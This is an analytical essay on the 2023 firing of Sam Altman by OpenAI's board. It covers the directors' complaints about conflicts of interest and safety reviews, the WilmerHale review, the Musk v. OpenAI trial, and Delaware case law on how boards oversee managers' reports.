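An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start the fund quickly and that, given its structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". OpenAI had always meant this to be temporary. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it also said the arrangement involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". This matches what Altman told the directors at the time, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In March 2024, OpenAI recorded in a securities filing that he no longer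 owned or controlled the fund. Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch, took over managing it.

Toner testified that Altman had "a financial stake" in the fund, and OpenAI denies it. They may disagree partly about what counts as a stake. The person who controls a venture fund normally receives a share of its profits, but he can hold legal title to the fund and give up that share. The fund's partnership agreement would show whether Altman had done so. Without it, the claim that he stood to profit is unproven.

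Toner's complaint that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund is stronger, because OpenAI's public explanation does not address it. The board could not properly apply its 2019 rule on conflicts of interest if it did not know what its members owned. Even if the arrangement earned Altman nothing, it gave him control of a fund the directors thought belonged to OpenAI. Axios asked whether he could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired, and OpenAI did not answer.

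Altman should have at least mentioned his ownership of the fund to the board, since the temporary arrangement lasted more than two years. His silence may have been innocent. If he received no money from the fund, he may have thought of his ownership as paperwork. Axios found it in federal securities filings, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide it.

### Seats on the board

The independent directors came to suspect that Altman wanted fewer people on the board who would challenge him. Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down.

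D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that gave users access to models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected that the board had already agreed that the test for an unacceptable conflict was close involvement with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to try to solve this with D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic.

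She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse". That is her interpretation, and it is reasonable to worry about a director who sells a competitor's models. But the board then had four independent directors and three executives, so D'Angelo's departure would have ended the independent majority.

The board was also deadlocked over new members. According to Heath, it had considered four AI safety experts: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds. His preference was defensible, since OpenAI was a fast-growing business and its board had just lost an experienced investor, Reid Hoffman. But the deadlock left the independent directors without additional support on the board.

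Toner and her co-authors wrote in the October 2023 paper comparing OpenAI with Anthropic that Anthropic had held back from commercialising its technology to avoid feeding the excitement about AI. The Decoder reports that their criticism of OpenAI for fuelling that excitement led to a confrontation between Altman and Toner. Altman then allegedly met other directors one-to-one about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, they realised he had falsely claimed that some of them supported her removal.

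McCauley was one of the directors whose views Altman allegedly misreported. In her deposition, she answered yes when a lawyer asked whether one reason for the firing was Altman's misrepresentation that she had said Toner "should obviously leave the board". McCauley is the best witness to her own remarks about Toner, but the published extract does not identify who heard Altman attribute this one to her, and that person would be a better witness to what he said.

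In The Decoder's account of Altman's side, his approach was "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and the discussions were a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate." He was entitled to argue that a director should not publicly praise a competitor at her own company's expense. Altman did not invent all the opposition to Toner, since Sutskever largely agreed with him. Sutskever called Toner's paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate", discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it.

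That might justify wanting Toner to leave, but it does not excuse misquoting McCauley to achieve it. Perhaps Altman turned a lukewarm remark into a firm one, as people do when they are lobbying. Even so, a chief executive who misreports directors' views to one another interferes with their ability to supervise him. If Toner had left, the three executives would have outnumbered the two remaining independent directors.

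The effort to remove Altman began before the dispute. Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that the directors were already talking "pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him." The dispute probably made them hurry, because Altman's campaign against Toner threatened to change the board before they had decided.

Eddy also asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic, and about merger talks between the two companies on the weekend after the firing. Sutskever opposed a merger and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". He said the talks were extremely brief and stopped because of practical obstacles. The talks began after the vote, when OpenAI was in crisis, so they are weak evidence that anyone fired Altman to help Anthropic.

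### The vote and the reasons for it

On 16 November 2023, the day before the announcement, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Lawler reported for The Verge that Toner said it was clear to all of them that they could not let Altman suspect what they were considering.

Sutskever later told Eddy that the process was "rushed", he thought "because the board was inexperienced" in board matters. His criticism also applies to him, since he was a director and his memo was part of the process. He had been thinking for a year about removing Altman, but the directors seem to have spent only weeks examining the evidence.

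Toner said in her deposition that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Field adds that the pattern included manipulation of the board's processes and problems with how Altman managed the company.

McCauley's deposition best shows how much of this concerned safety. A lawyer put six matters to her, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision. Three were about formal safety reviews: the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India and the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. The other three were the launch of ChatGPT, the failure to add a safety expert to the board and what Altman had said about McCauley's view of Toner.

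Half the items on the list were therefore about safety processes, or two-thirds if the ChatGPT item is counted. But the lawyer chose the items, and McCauley did not rank them. The list also omits the Startup Fund, which Toner has repeatedly cited. Safety reviews came up much less in the parts of Sutskever's memo that Eddy examined, where most of the complaints were about how Altman treated his colleagues.

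The directors objected that they could not supervise a chief executive whose statements they had to check. In a statement two days after the firing, the board said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Safety reviews were an important part of that argument because the board existed largely to make sure OpenAI developed AI safely. But the directors do not seem to have concluded that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model.

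### Depending on management again

The independent directors turned to Sutskever and Murati because they no longer trusted what Altman told them. But Sutskever and Murati were also part of management, and both had personal interests. Sutskever already wanted Altman dismissed and had a grievance over how Altman had dealt with him and Jakub Pachocki. Murati was complaining about her own boss, and the directors made her interim CEO in his place. The directors therefore needed to check what the two said as carefully as they would have checked Altman's statements, though these interests don't make what they said false.

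The independent directors learned about the GPT-4 Turbo incident through two executives, Murati and Sutskever, but they learned about the other incidents involving safety reviews in other ways.

The executives' accounts made innocent explanations less plausible. Altman might have forgotten to mention one thing to the board and misunderstood another, but carelessness towards a part-time board was a less convincing excuse if people who worked with him every day described the same behaviour. This inference was reasonable, though its strength depended on how independent the two witnesses were. They had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", as Sutskever confirmed at the trial, and Murati had supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, so the directors had something closer to one source than two.

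An interview with Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon could have given them another. But any of these people might have told Altman, who could then have rallied his supporters or pressed harder for Toner's removal. That risk was a good reason to keep the inquiry small, but a weaker reason to leave it almost entirely to Sutskever, who had already decided what it should conclude and whose vote the independent directors needed.

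The directors also needed Murati's support after the vote, when employees wanted to know why Altman had been fired. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and did not seem to understand that her own support would help to legitimize it.

In a text to Altman that weekend, Murati wrote that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. In the messages Field quotes, she does not mention that she had supplied some of those reasons herself. She was the first to sign the employees' letter threatening a mass departure to Microsoft, and Sutskever signed it too. He later testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, not because he had come to doubt what he wrote in the memo.

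## OpenAI's rebuttals, the outside review and the trial

Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023 with the accusation against him unresolved. The new board commissioned an outside review of the firing, which OpenAI has since used to answer the former directors' criticisms. A jury in Musk's lawsuit later heard testimony from Altman and Sutskever, and recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati. Neither the review nor the trial produced a public finding on whether Altman had misinformed the directors about safety reviews.

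### The WilmerHale review

The board asked two of its new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee the review. OpenAI (2023) said in an 8 December update that they had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm had examined Altman's dismissal as chief executive and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman from the board. It also looked at management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board, and at others the firm found itself. It read more than 30,000 documents and held "dozens" of interviews with former directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. The summary does not include the exact number of interviews or the witnesses' names.

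WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the firing. It concluded that the board's statement of 17 November, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. The directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale ruled out several other motives, including concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

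The lawyers also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. They concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

Sutskever's deposition a year and a half later supported these findings about process. He called the process rushed and admitted that he had not spoken to several of the people named in his memo.

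Taylor and Summers recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Altman, who had returned as chief executive without a board seat, regained his seat, and three new directors joined. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Both changes are relevant to problems the old directors had faced, since they had learned late that Altman owned the Startup Fund and had found out about the test in India by chance. OpenAI did not link the changes to any particular finding.

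Taylor and Summers were not ideal overseers of the review. They had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman, and a finding that he had deceived his directors would have cast doubt on that deal. Still, the published conclusions do not favor him entirely. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, a significant concession to people who had tried to remove the chief executive he was returning to the board.

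### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI published WilmerHale's conclusions without the evidence or reasoning behind them, and it is unclear whether a full written report exists. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report", and PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, refers to a report that OpenAI has not made public. But in its announcement, OpenAI said only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times and that the committee reviewed the findings, which could have been presented in a long document, in slides or orally. Journalists may have assumed that such a large review ended in a written report.

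If WilmerHale wrote a report, it may explain how the firm assessed each incident, and OpenAI could still release it. If the lawyers gave their findings only orally, the only record of their reasoning may be notes and the memories of the people they briefed.

WilmerHale was in a good position to investigate the claims about safety reviews. The problems brought to the old board almost certainly included those in the Sutskever memo, among them the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. The firm could also ask for the Deployment Safety Board's decisions on GPT-4 and for any messages between Altman and Jason Kwon about legal advice. It may have learned whether Altman's statements were wrong, and perhaps whether he knew they were. If it reached conclusions on those points, OpenAI did not publish them.

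OpenAI had ordinary reasons for publishing so little. Witnesses speak more freely when they expect confidentiality, and a detailed report would have helped anyone who wanted to sue the company. But outsiders cannot check conclusions published without the evidence, so they have less reason to rely on them.

Musk's lawyers made a similar objection before the trial. According to PYMNTS, they argued that OpenAI planned to give jurors a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the review's scope and independence. They also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent law firm instead of weighing the facts themselves.

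In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted most of what they asked for. She let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but barred defence witnesses from testifying that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results. She reasoned that discussing the review's scope or nature would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself." She did not rule that WilmerHale had been biased or wrong, but her order meant that the jury never got to assess OpenAI's main public answer to its former directors.

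### Why the finding on product safety does not answer Toner

When Toner's podcast interview came out in May 2024, OpenAI cited the review in response. Taylor said WilmerHale had concluded that the firing was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". He and Summers made a broader claim in their reply in The Economist, writing that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern had made replacing Altman necessary.

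The finding is probably right about the directors' motives. Toner and McCauley have since said that they could not trust or supervise Altman, and have not said that they fired him to stop a dangerous model. Many people wondered after the firing whether the board had seen something alarming in OpenAI's research, and OpenAI was entitled to correct that impression.

But Toner's complaint was that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, which could be true even if every model the company had released was safe. Suppose a finance director tells a board that the auditors have approved three sets of accounts when they have approved only one. The board might dismiss him because it could no longer rely on his reports, even if it did not fear that the company was about to run out of money.

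The published findings do not contradict Toner's claim. They do not mention the Deployment Safety Board, the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India or GPT-4 Turbo. They list concerns that did not motivate the directors, including OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners. Altman's statements to the board are not on the list, but that does not show that WilmerHale found them to be false. The firm had accepted the board's public explanation, which was about how Altman communicated with it, so it could hardly have listed his statements to the board.

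WilmerHale accepted that the former directors had given their real reasons for firing Altman, which helps their case. The firm did not say publicly whether they were right about him. On the call with reporters, Taylor described the matter as "simply a breakdown in trust", which doesn't explain why the directors stopped trusting Altman or whether they had good grounds.

A better argument for OpenAI is WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. If the lawyers had concluded that he repeatedly and deliberately lied to the board about important matters, it would have been strange to treat his dismissal as optional. The finding is therefore some evidence that they did not reach that conclusion, but much weaker evidence that everything he told the directors was accurate, because a board has wide discretion over whether to keep its chief executive, and a careless mistake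 about safety approvals would not oblige it to dismiss him.

The same finding also shows that Taylor and Summers established little in The Economist. If nothing Altman did made it necessary to remove him, then no safety concern did either, and Toner's claim could still be true.

### Altman's own replies

Altman responded to Toner himself at the end of May 2024, speaking by video to the AI for Good summit in Geneva. He said he disagreed with her recollection of events, but declined to rebut her claims line by line. Differing memories might explain different accounts of a conversation, but they are a less convincing answer on the GPT-4 approvals, because Toner reportedly compared what he had said with the documentation soon afterward.

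Altman testified about the firing on 12 May 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026), he said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", but that he was "not trying to deceive the board." He also denied misleading anyone in the company.

Altman said he was not trying to deceive the board, which could be true even if he was wrong about the GPT-4 approvals. According to SiliconANGLE's paraphrase, he also denied misleading anyone, which is a broader claim because people can mislead others by accident. That denial is hard to reconcile with Toner's discovery about the approvals, unless she or the journalists who reported it were wrong.

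"Misunderstandings" also fits some incidents better than others. Altman may have misunderstood what the Deployment Safety Board had decided, or what a lawyer had told him about GPT-4 Turbo. But the directors complained that he told them nothing about ChatGPT and India, so they had no statement of his to misunderstand. At most, he might have misjudged what they wanted to know.

Altman also questioned the board's stated reason for firing him. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised the charge that Altman had not been consistently candid, Altman replied, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added that "they asked me to come back the next morning." Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports both remarks but not what he thought the other reason was.

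The directors had not expected the firing to destabilise OpenAI, and they may have invited Altman back so soon to save the company, without changing their minds about his honesty. Sutskever also later signed the letter calling for Altman's return while continuing to stand by the accusations in his memo.

Altman is right that the directors had several grievances. McCauley testified that the failure to add a safety expert to the board contributed to the decision. Altman's suggestion that the board was hiding its motives is harder to reconcile with the WilmerHale review, which found that the board's public statement had accurately recounted its reasons. OpenAI cannot easily use the review to dismiss Toner's account while its chief executive questions the board's stated reasons.

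According to the Daily Journal, Molo's cross-examination focused more on Altman's character than on his account of particular events. Molo began by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, then rephrased the question several times. Altman conceded that he had heard people call him deceptive and a liar. We learn little about safety reviews from these exchanges. The newspaper doesn't report Molo asking the more useful questions of who told Altman that three GPT-4 enhancements had approval, or which lawyer had advised him about GPT-4 Turbo. Nor does it report any attempt by Altman's own lawyer, William Savitt, to have him explain either matter.

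### Musk's claims and the verdict

The lawsuit was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit laboratory into a business. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets dedicated to a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted Altman removed and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's side answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it.

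*OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing, agreeing with Musk's lawyers that they were relevant to his charitable trust and fraud claims. At the trial, the former directors' testimony also gave jurors a reason to doubt Altman's word. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

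On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whether they believed Altman. Musk had three years to bring his claims, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), and he did not sue until 2024. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

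The verdict form shows that the jury answered questions only about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The jurors therefore did not decide whether Altman had been candid with the board. They may have disbelieved Musk about when he learned of OpenAI's plans, but that would not show what they thought of Altman.

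Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled what the board knew, because whether a charity's leaders misused its assets is a separate question from whether they misled its board.

Musk said he would appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the Washington Examiner reported in *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Decoder's article describes only this announcement, although its headline presents the appeal as already under way. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a factual issue, and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026). Any new trial would still concern Musk's claims about the charity, and Altman's candour to the board would be supporting evidence at most.

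### What the jury could hear

The trial is useful as evidence on the safety reviews because of the testimony and documents it made public, but the judge's rulings limited what the jurors heard. In her pretrial order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she excluded a Wall Street Journal article of 28 March 2025 about the firing, almost certainly Keach Hagey's, as hearsay (a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true). She also excluded the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted or responded to the article. Hagey's article gave the fullest early account of the GPT-4 approvals, so this ruling may be one reason why reports of the trial contain so little about them.

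Gonzalez Rogers allowed testimony about the Economist article because Toner and McCauley had written it. But the article made only general claims about safety protocols, so it was a poor substitute for evidence about a particular review.

Musk's expert on AI safety, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, also did not offer opinions on OpenAI's specific safety practices. The judge let him testify about the risks of AI and the incentives that drive companies to develop it. His testimony could help jurors understand why a safety review might matter, but not decide whether the Deployment Safety Board worked well or whether Altman had described its decisions correctly.

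### The interests of the parties and witnesses

Altman and Brockman both had strong reasons to reject the suggestion that Altman had misled OpenAI's board. Altman's job was at stake in the lawsuit, and Brockman revealed during the trial that his share of the company was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI also had a great deal to lose, as AP valued it at $852 billion and reported that it was moving towards a stock market listing.

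Musk was also a competitor. He launched the AI company xAI in 2023, and by the time of the trial it was part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which was preparing for its own stock market listing, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. xAI had also bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. Musk asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to himself, but xAI could have benefited if OpenAI lost its chief executive and had to pay many billions of dollars. Gonzalez Rogers ruled before the trial that Musk's involvement in xAI was "highly relevant", and that his credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue.

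Musk's interests do little to discredit Toner and McCauley, who had made their main complaints publicly before he filed this lawsuit in August 2024. But they have their own reason to be partial, because they are defending a decision that failed and led to the loss of their board seats. That might lead them to remember Altman's conduct as worse than it was, but it would not explain a discrepancy between his words and the Deployment Safety Board's records, if Toner's account of those records is accurate.

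Sutskever had competing interests. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered him to give a second deposition about his stake in OpenAI and to hand over the memo about Brockman, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). MLex names Brockman as the memo's author, but Sutskever had testified that he wrote it himself. Sutskever stood to lose money on his OpenAI shares if his testimony damaged the company, which adds some weight to his decision to stand by the charge that Altman persistently lied. But he had also co-founded a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, so he might benefit if people thought less of OpenAI.

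## What Delaware law expects of directors who depend on management's reports

OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law set the duties of its directors and officers. Delaware judges have often had to decide what directors should do about managers who withhold bad news. Most of these cases concern commercial companies, and none concerns OpenAI, but they provide a standard for judging both Altman and the directors who fired him.

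### Relying on what officers report

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports and statements from its officers and employees. They can also rely on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The protection also covers corporations without shareholders, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, unless their certificates of incorporation provide otherwise. Without it, few people would agree to be part-time directors, because they could never check everything managers told them.

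A director who believed Altman's reported claim that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three GPT-4 enhancements would have had this protection. But once Helen Toner had found only one approval, she had a reason to doubt him and would have had more trouble defending accepting his next such claim without question. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever could not have relied on the figure if they knew it was wrong.

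Section 141(e) gives directors less protection when management stays silent, because they cannot rely on a report that nobody made. For the launch of ChatGPT and Microsoft's test in India, the directors' earlier efforts to make sure such news would reach them matter more.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Directors' duty of oversight under Delaware law dates from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health care company in legal trouble over payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors should judge in good faith whether the company's reporting system will bring them the right information in time. They do not have to know every detail of the business. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and then consciously fail to monitor them.

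Either breach requires bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Allen called this possibly the hardest theory in corporation law to win a judgment on.

Shareholders usually make such claims in derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf. If they have not first asked the board to sue, they must show that it could not have considered the request impartially. A judge deciding whether to dismiss the suit draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour, so a ruling that lets a case continue rests on detailed allegations, often backed by company records, rather than on facts proved at trial.

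### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made little besides ice cream. In 2015, an outbreak of listeria bacteria in its products killed three people. A shareholder sued, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Leo Strine described what managers had known and what the board had heard.

From 2009, inspectors repeatedly found problems at Blue Bell's plants, including condensation dripping into unfilled cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported positive results from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January 2014. The board met on 29 January, but the minutes record no discussion of these results.

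The directors did hear good news from the vice-president of operations, Greg Bridges. In April he mentioned a good report from a Texas environmental regulator, and in September he told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board met again on 19 February 2015, six days after Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had also found listeria in its samples, and again did not discuss listeria. It first did so on 25 February, two days after the company began a limited recall.

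Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject, and did not require managers to pass on important safety reports. The directors answered that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. A lower court had dismissed the case, reasoning that the shareholder was really complaining about how well the reporting system had worked.

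The Supreme Court reversed that decision and let the case proceed. Strine wrote that managers probably touch on some operational issue at every board meeting of any company, so the duty would mean nothing if such briefings satisfied it. The board had to make a good-faith effort to set up its own system for monitoring food safety, which he called "mission critical" for an ice cream company.

Blue Bell also had a corporate structure a little like OpenAI's. The corporation that the shareholder sued held a majority interest in the partnership that made the ice cream. Strine approved of the lower court's decision to treat the whole enterprise as one. By the same reasoning, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could hardly have treated model safety as a matter for its subsidiaries alone.

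### Boeing before and after its reforms

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The plane's flight-control software could force its nose down if one sensor gave a faulty reading. Shareholders sued, alleging that employees had raised safety concerns about the plane with managers but that those concerns never reached the board.

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim against Boeing's directors proceed. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and did not require managers to report on it. Managers reported when they chose to, and mostly passed on favourable or strategic information. Zurn also found it reasonable to infer that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. They had accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe and treated the crash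 largely as a public relations problem.

In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, filed soon after this ruling, Boeing's directors stressed that Zurn had ruled early in the case and on a partial record, and said they were confident that the full record would help them. The parties settled before that was tested. Zurn (2026) records in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the settlement brought the company $237.5 million and required major governance changes. Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety, adopted extensive reporting requirements and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

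In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back or recorded removing them. Shareholders sued again, but this time Zurn dismissed the case. The board now discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Managers were supposed to report significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

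The shareholders argued that the directors had ignored warnings in dozens of these reports. Zurn answered that many of the reports described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and that others had no demonstrated connection to the missing bolts. Managers had told the board that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and admitted in 2023 that their efforts to fix this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. But the managers were still working on it, and Zurn saw no bad faith in the board's response. She wrote that even gross negligence would not have made the directors liable.

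Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) concludes that bad faith is still hard to allege successfully, even after a major accident, because judges examine the board's conduct in detail and do not assume the board was at fault. A board can meet this legal standard and still supervise a company poorly. Boeing's reporting system protected its directors from liability but did not prevent the door plug from coming off the plane.

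### What officers must tell the board

Strine and Zurn mainly considered what directors should have done. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster considered the duties of people who report to directors, in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, who ran human resources from 2015 until the company dismissed him for cause in 2019. According to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*, his job was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace". The shareholders accused him of disregarding sexual harassment at the company and taking part in it.

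Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive Potential Caremark Liability* (2023) recounts Fairhurst's argument that Delaware law did not recognise oversight claims against officers. Laster rejected that argument in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), partly because officers run the company day to day, so directors will get relevant and timely information only if officers gather it and pass it on. Officers must therefore make a good-faith effort to do so, and must report warning signs to their superiors or the board. An officer's duty normally covers his own area of responsibility, which for a chief executive is the whole company.

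Laster issued his ruling shortly after the test in India, but O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) describes it as clarifying earlier law and confirming what many lawyers already believed. Altman therefore could not easily have argued that officers had no such duty in 2022.

An officer, like a director, breaches the duty only by acting in bad faith. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the case against both the former officers and the board on 1 March 2023. The court dismissed the claims against Fairhurst because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of deciding impartially whether to sue him.

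### Whether OpenAI's board had a reporting system

The cases suggest some basic things to look for at OpenAI.

| | Blue Bell before the outbreak | Boeing before the crashes | Boeing after its reforms | OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee on safety | No | No | Yes | None publicly known |
| Regular board discussion of safety | No | No | At every meeting | Not publicly known |
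| Duty on managers to send the board safety reports | No | No | Yes | None publicly known before December 2023 |

On the public evidence, OpenAI's board looks more like Blue Bell's than like Boeing's after its reforms. Altman spent hours briefing the directors in winter 2022, but Blue Bell's managers also briefed their board. If Altman alone decided what to include, the briefings were not what Strine meant by a reporting system. In their published testimony and interviews, the former directors do not mention asking for regular reports on the Deployment Safety Board's decisions.

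The evidence is incomplete, though, because OpenAI has not published its board minutes, and Strine relied heavily on Blue Bell's. OpenAI's minutes might show that safety was a regular agenda item, or that a director asked for reports and management resisted.

The independent directors also did several things that would make bad faith very hard to prove. Toner asked for the DSB's paperwork and read it. The board considered AI safety experts as new directors, and the independent directors eventually helped dismiss a chief executive whose reports they no longer trusted. Even the director who took Nathan Labenz's warning about GPT-4 to management would probably have met the legal standard, which requires only that directors respond in good faith, even if they respond poorly.

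Altman's alleged silence could count for or against the directors. Strine cites an earlier case that a court dismissed even though managers had intentionally kept information from the board's audit committee. That board had a system to watch for such problems, and the managers evaded it. At Blue Bell, by contrast, the managers' silence helped to show that the board had no such system. So Altman would bear most of the blame if OpenAI's directors had required reports on breached safety reviews and he withheld one, but his silence would also reflect badly on the directors if they had required none.

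### Whether Altman had to report the test in India

As chief executive, Altman was responsible for OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. If he knew that Microsoft had given users GPT-4 without the DSB's approval, there is a good argument that he had to tell the board. The DSB was OpenAI's main known safeguard before a release, and safety was at least as central to the nonprofit's mission as food safety was to Blue Bell's business.

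OpenAI's lawyers could reply that no law required the review. Zurn distinguished the risk that a company will break the law, which directors have little freedom to ignore, from business risk, which they have wide discretion to manage. She wanted warnings clear enough to show that the company was violating the law or heading for serious harm. Microsoft had apparently broken an agreement with OpenAI, and Rosie Campbell, who criticised the test under oath, thought the model itself posed little risk. On this view, the test raised a dispute with a business partner, and Altman could decide whether it was worth the board's time.

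That reply is weaker for a charity than it would be for Boeing. A commercial company can usually take a lawful safety risk to make money, but the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal duty to pursue its mission. They could hardly judge whether the Microsoft partnership served that mission without knowing that Microsoft had bypassed the joint safety review. This argument is untested, because Delaware judges have not settled how far the oversight duty extends to a charity's voluntary safety rules.

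Altman would have violated the duty only if he had acted in bad faith. Forgetting to mention the test, or misjudging its importance, would not be enough. A plaintiff would need evidence that he knew the directors ought to hear about the breach and deliberately kept it from them, and no such evidence is public. The same standard would apply to Brockman and Sutskever if they knew about the test.

An employee told Tasha McCauley about the breach. Once warned, she and any directors she told could no longer blame Altman's silence if they failed to follow up. What they did is not publicly known.

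### Who could hold them to it

OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders to bring a derivative suit. Its directors answered mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who do not supervise charities day to day. Boeing adopted its safety committee and reporting rules as part of a settlement with shareholders, but nobody had comparable power to press OpenAI's board for such changes. The independent directors would therefore have had to demand regular safety reports themselves, and they had the votes to do so until Will Hurd left in July 2023.

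## What the incidents have in common and which checks would have caught them

Former directors and others have described five occasions in 2022 and 2023 when OpenAI's board lacked information about a launch, a warning or a safety review.

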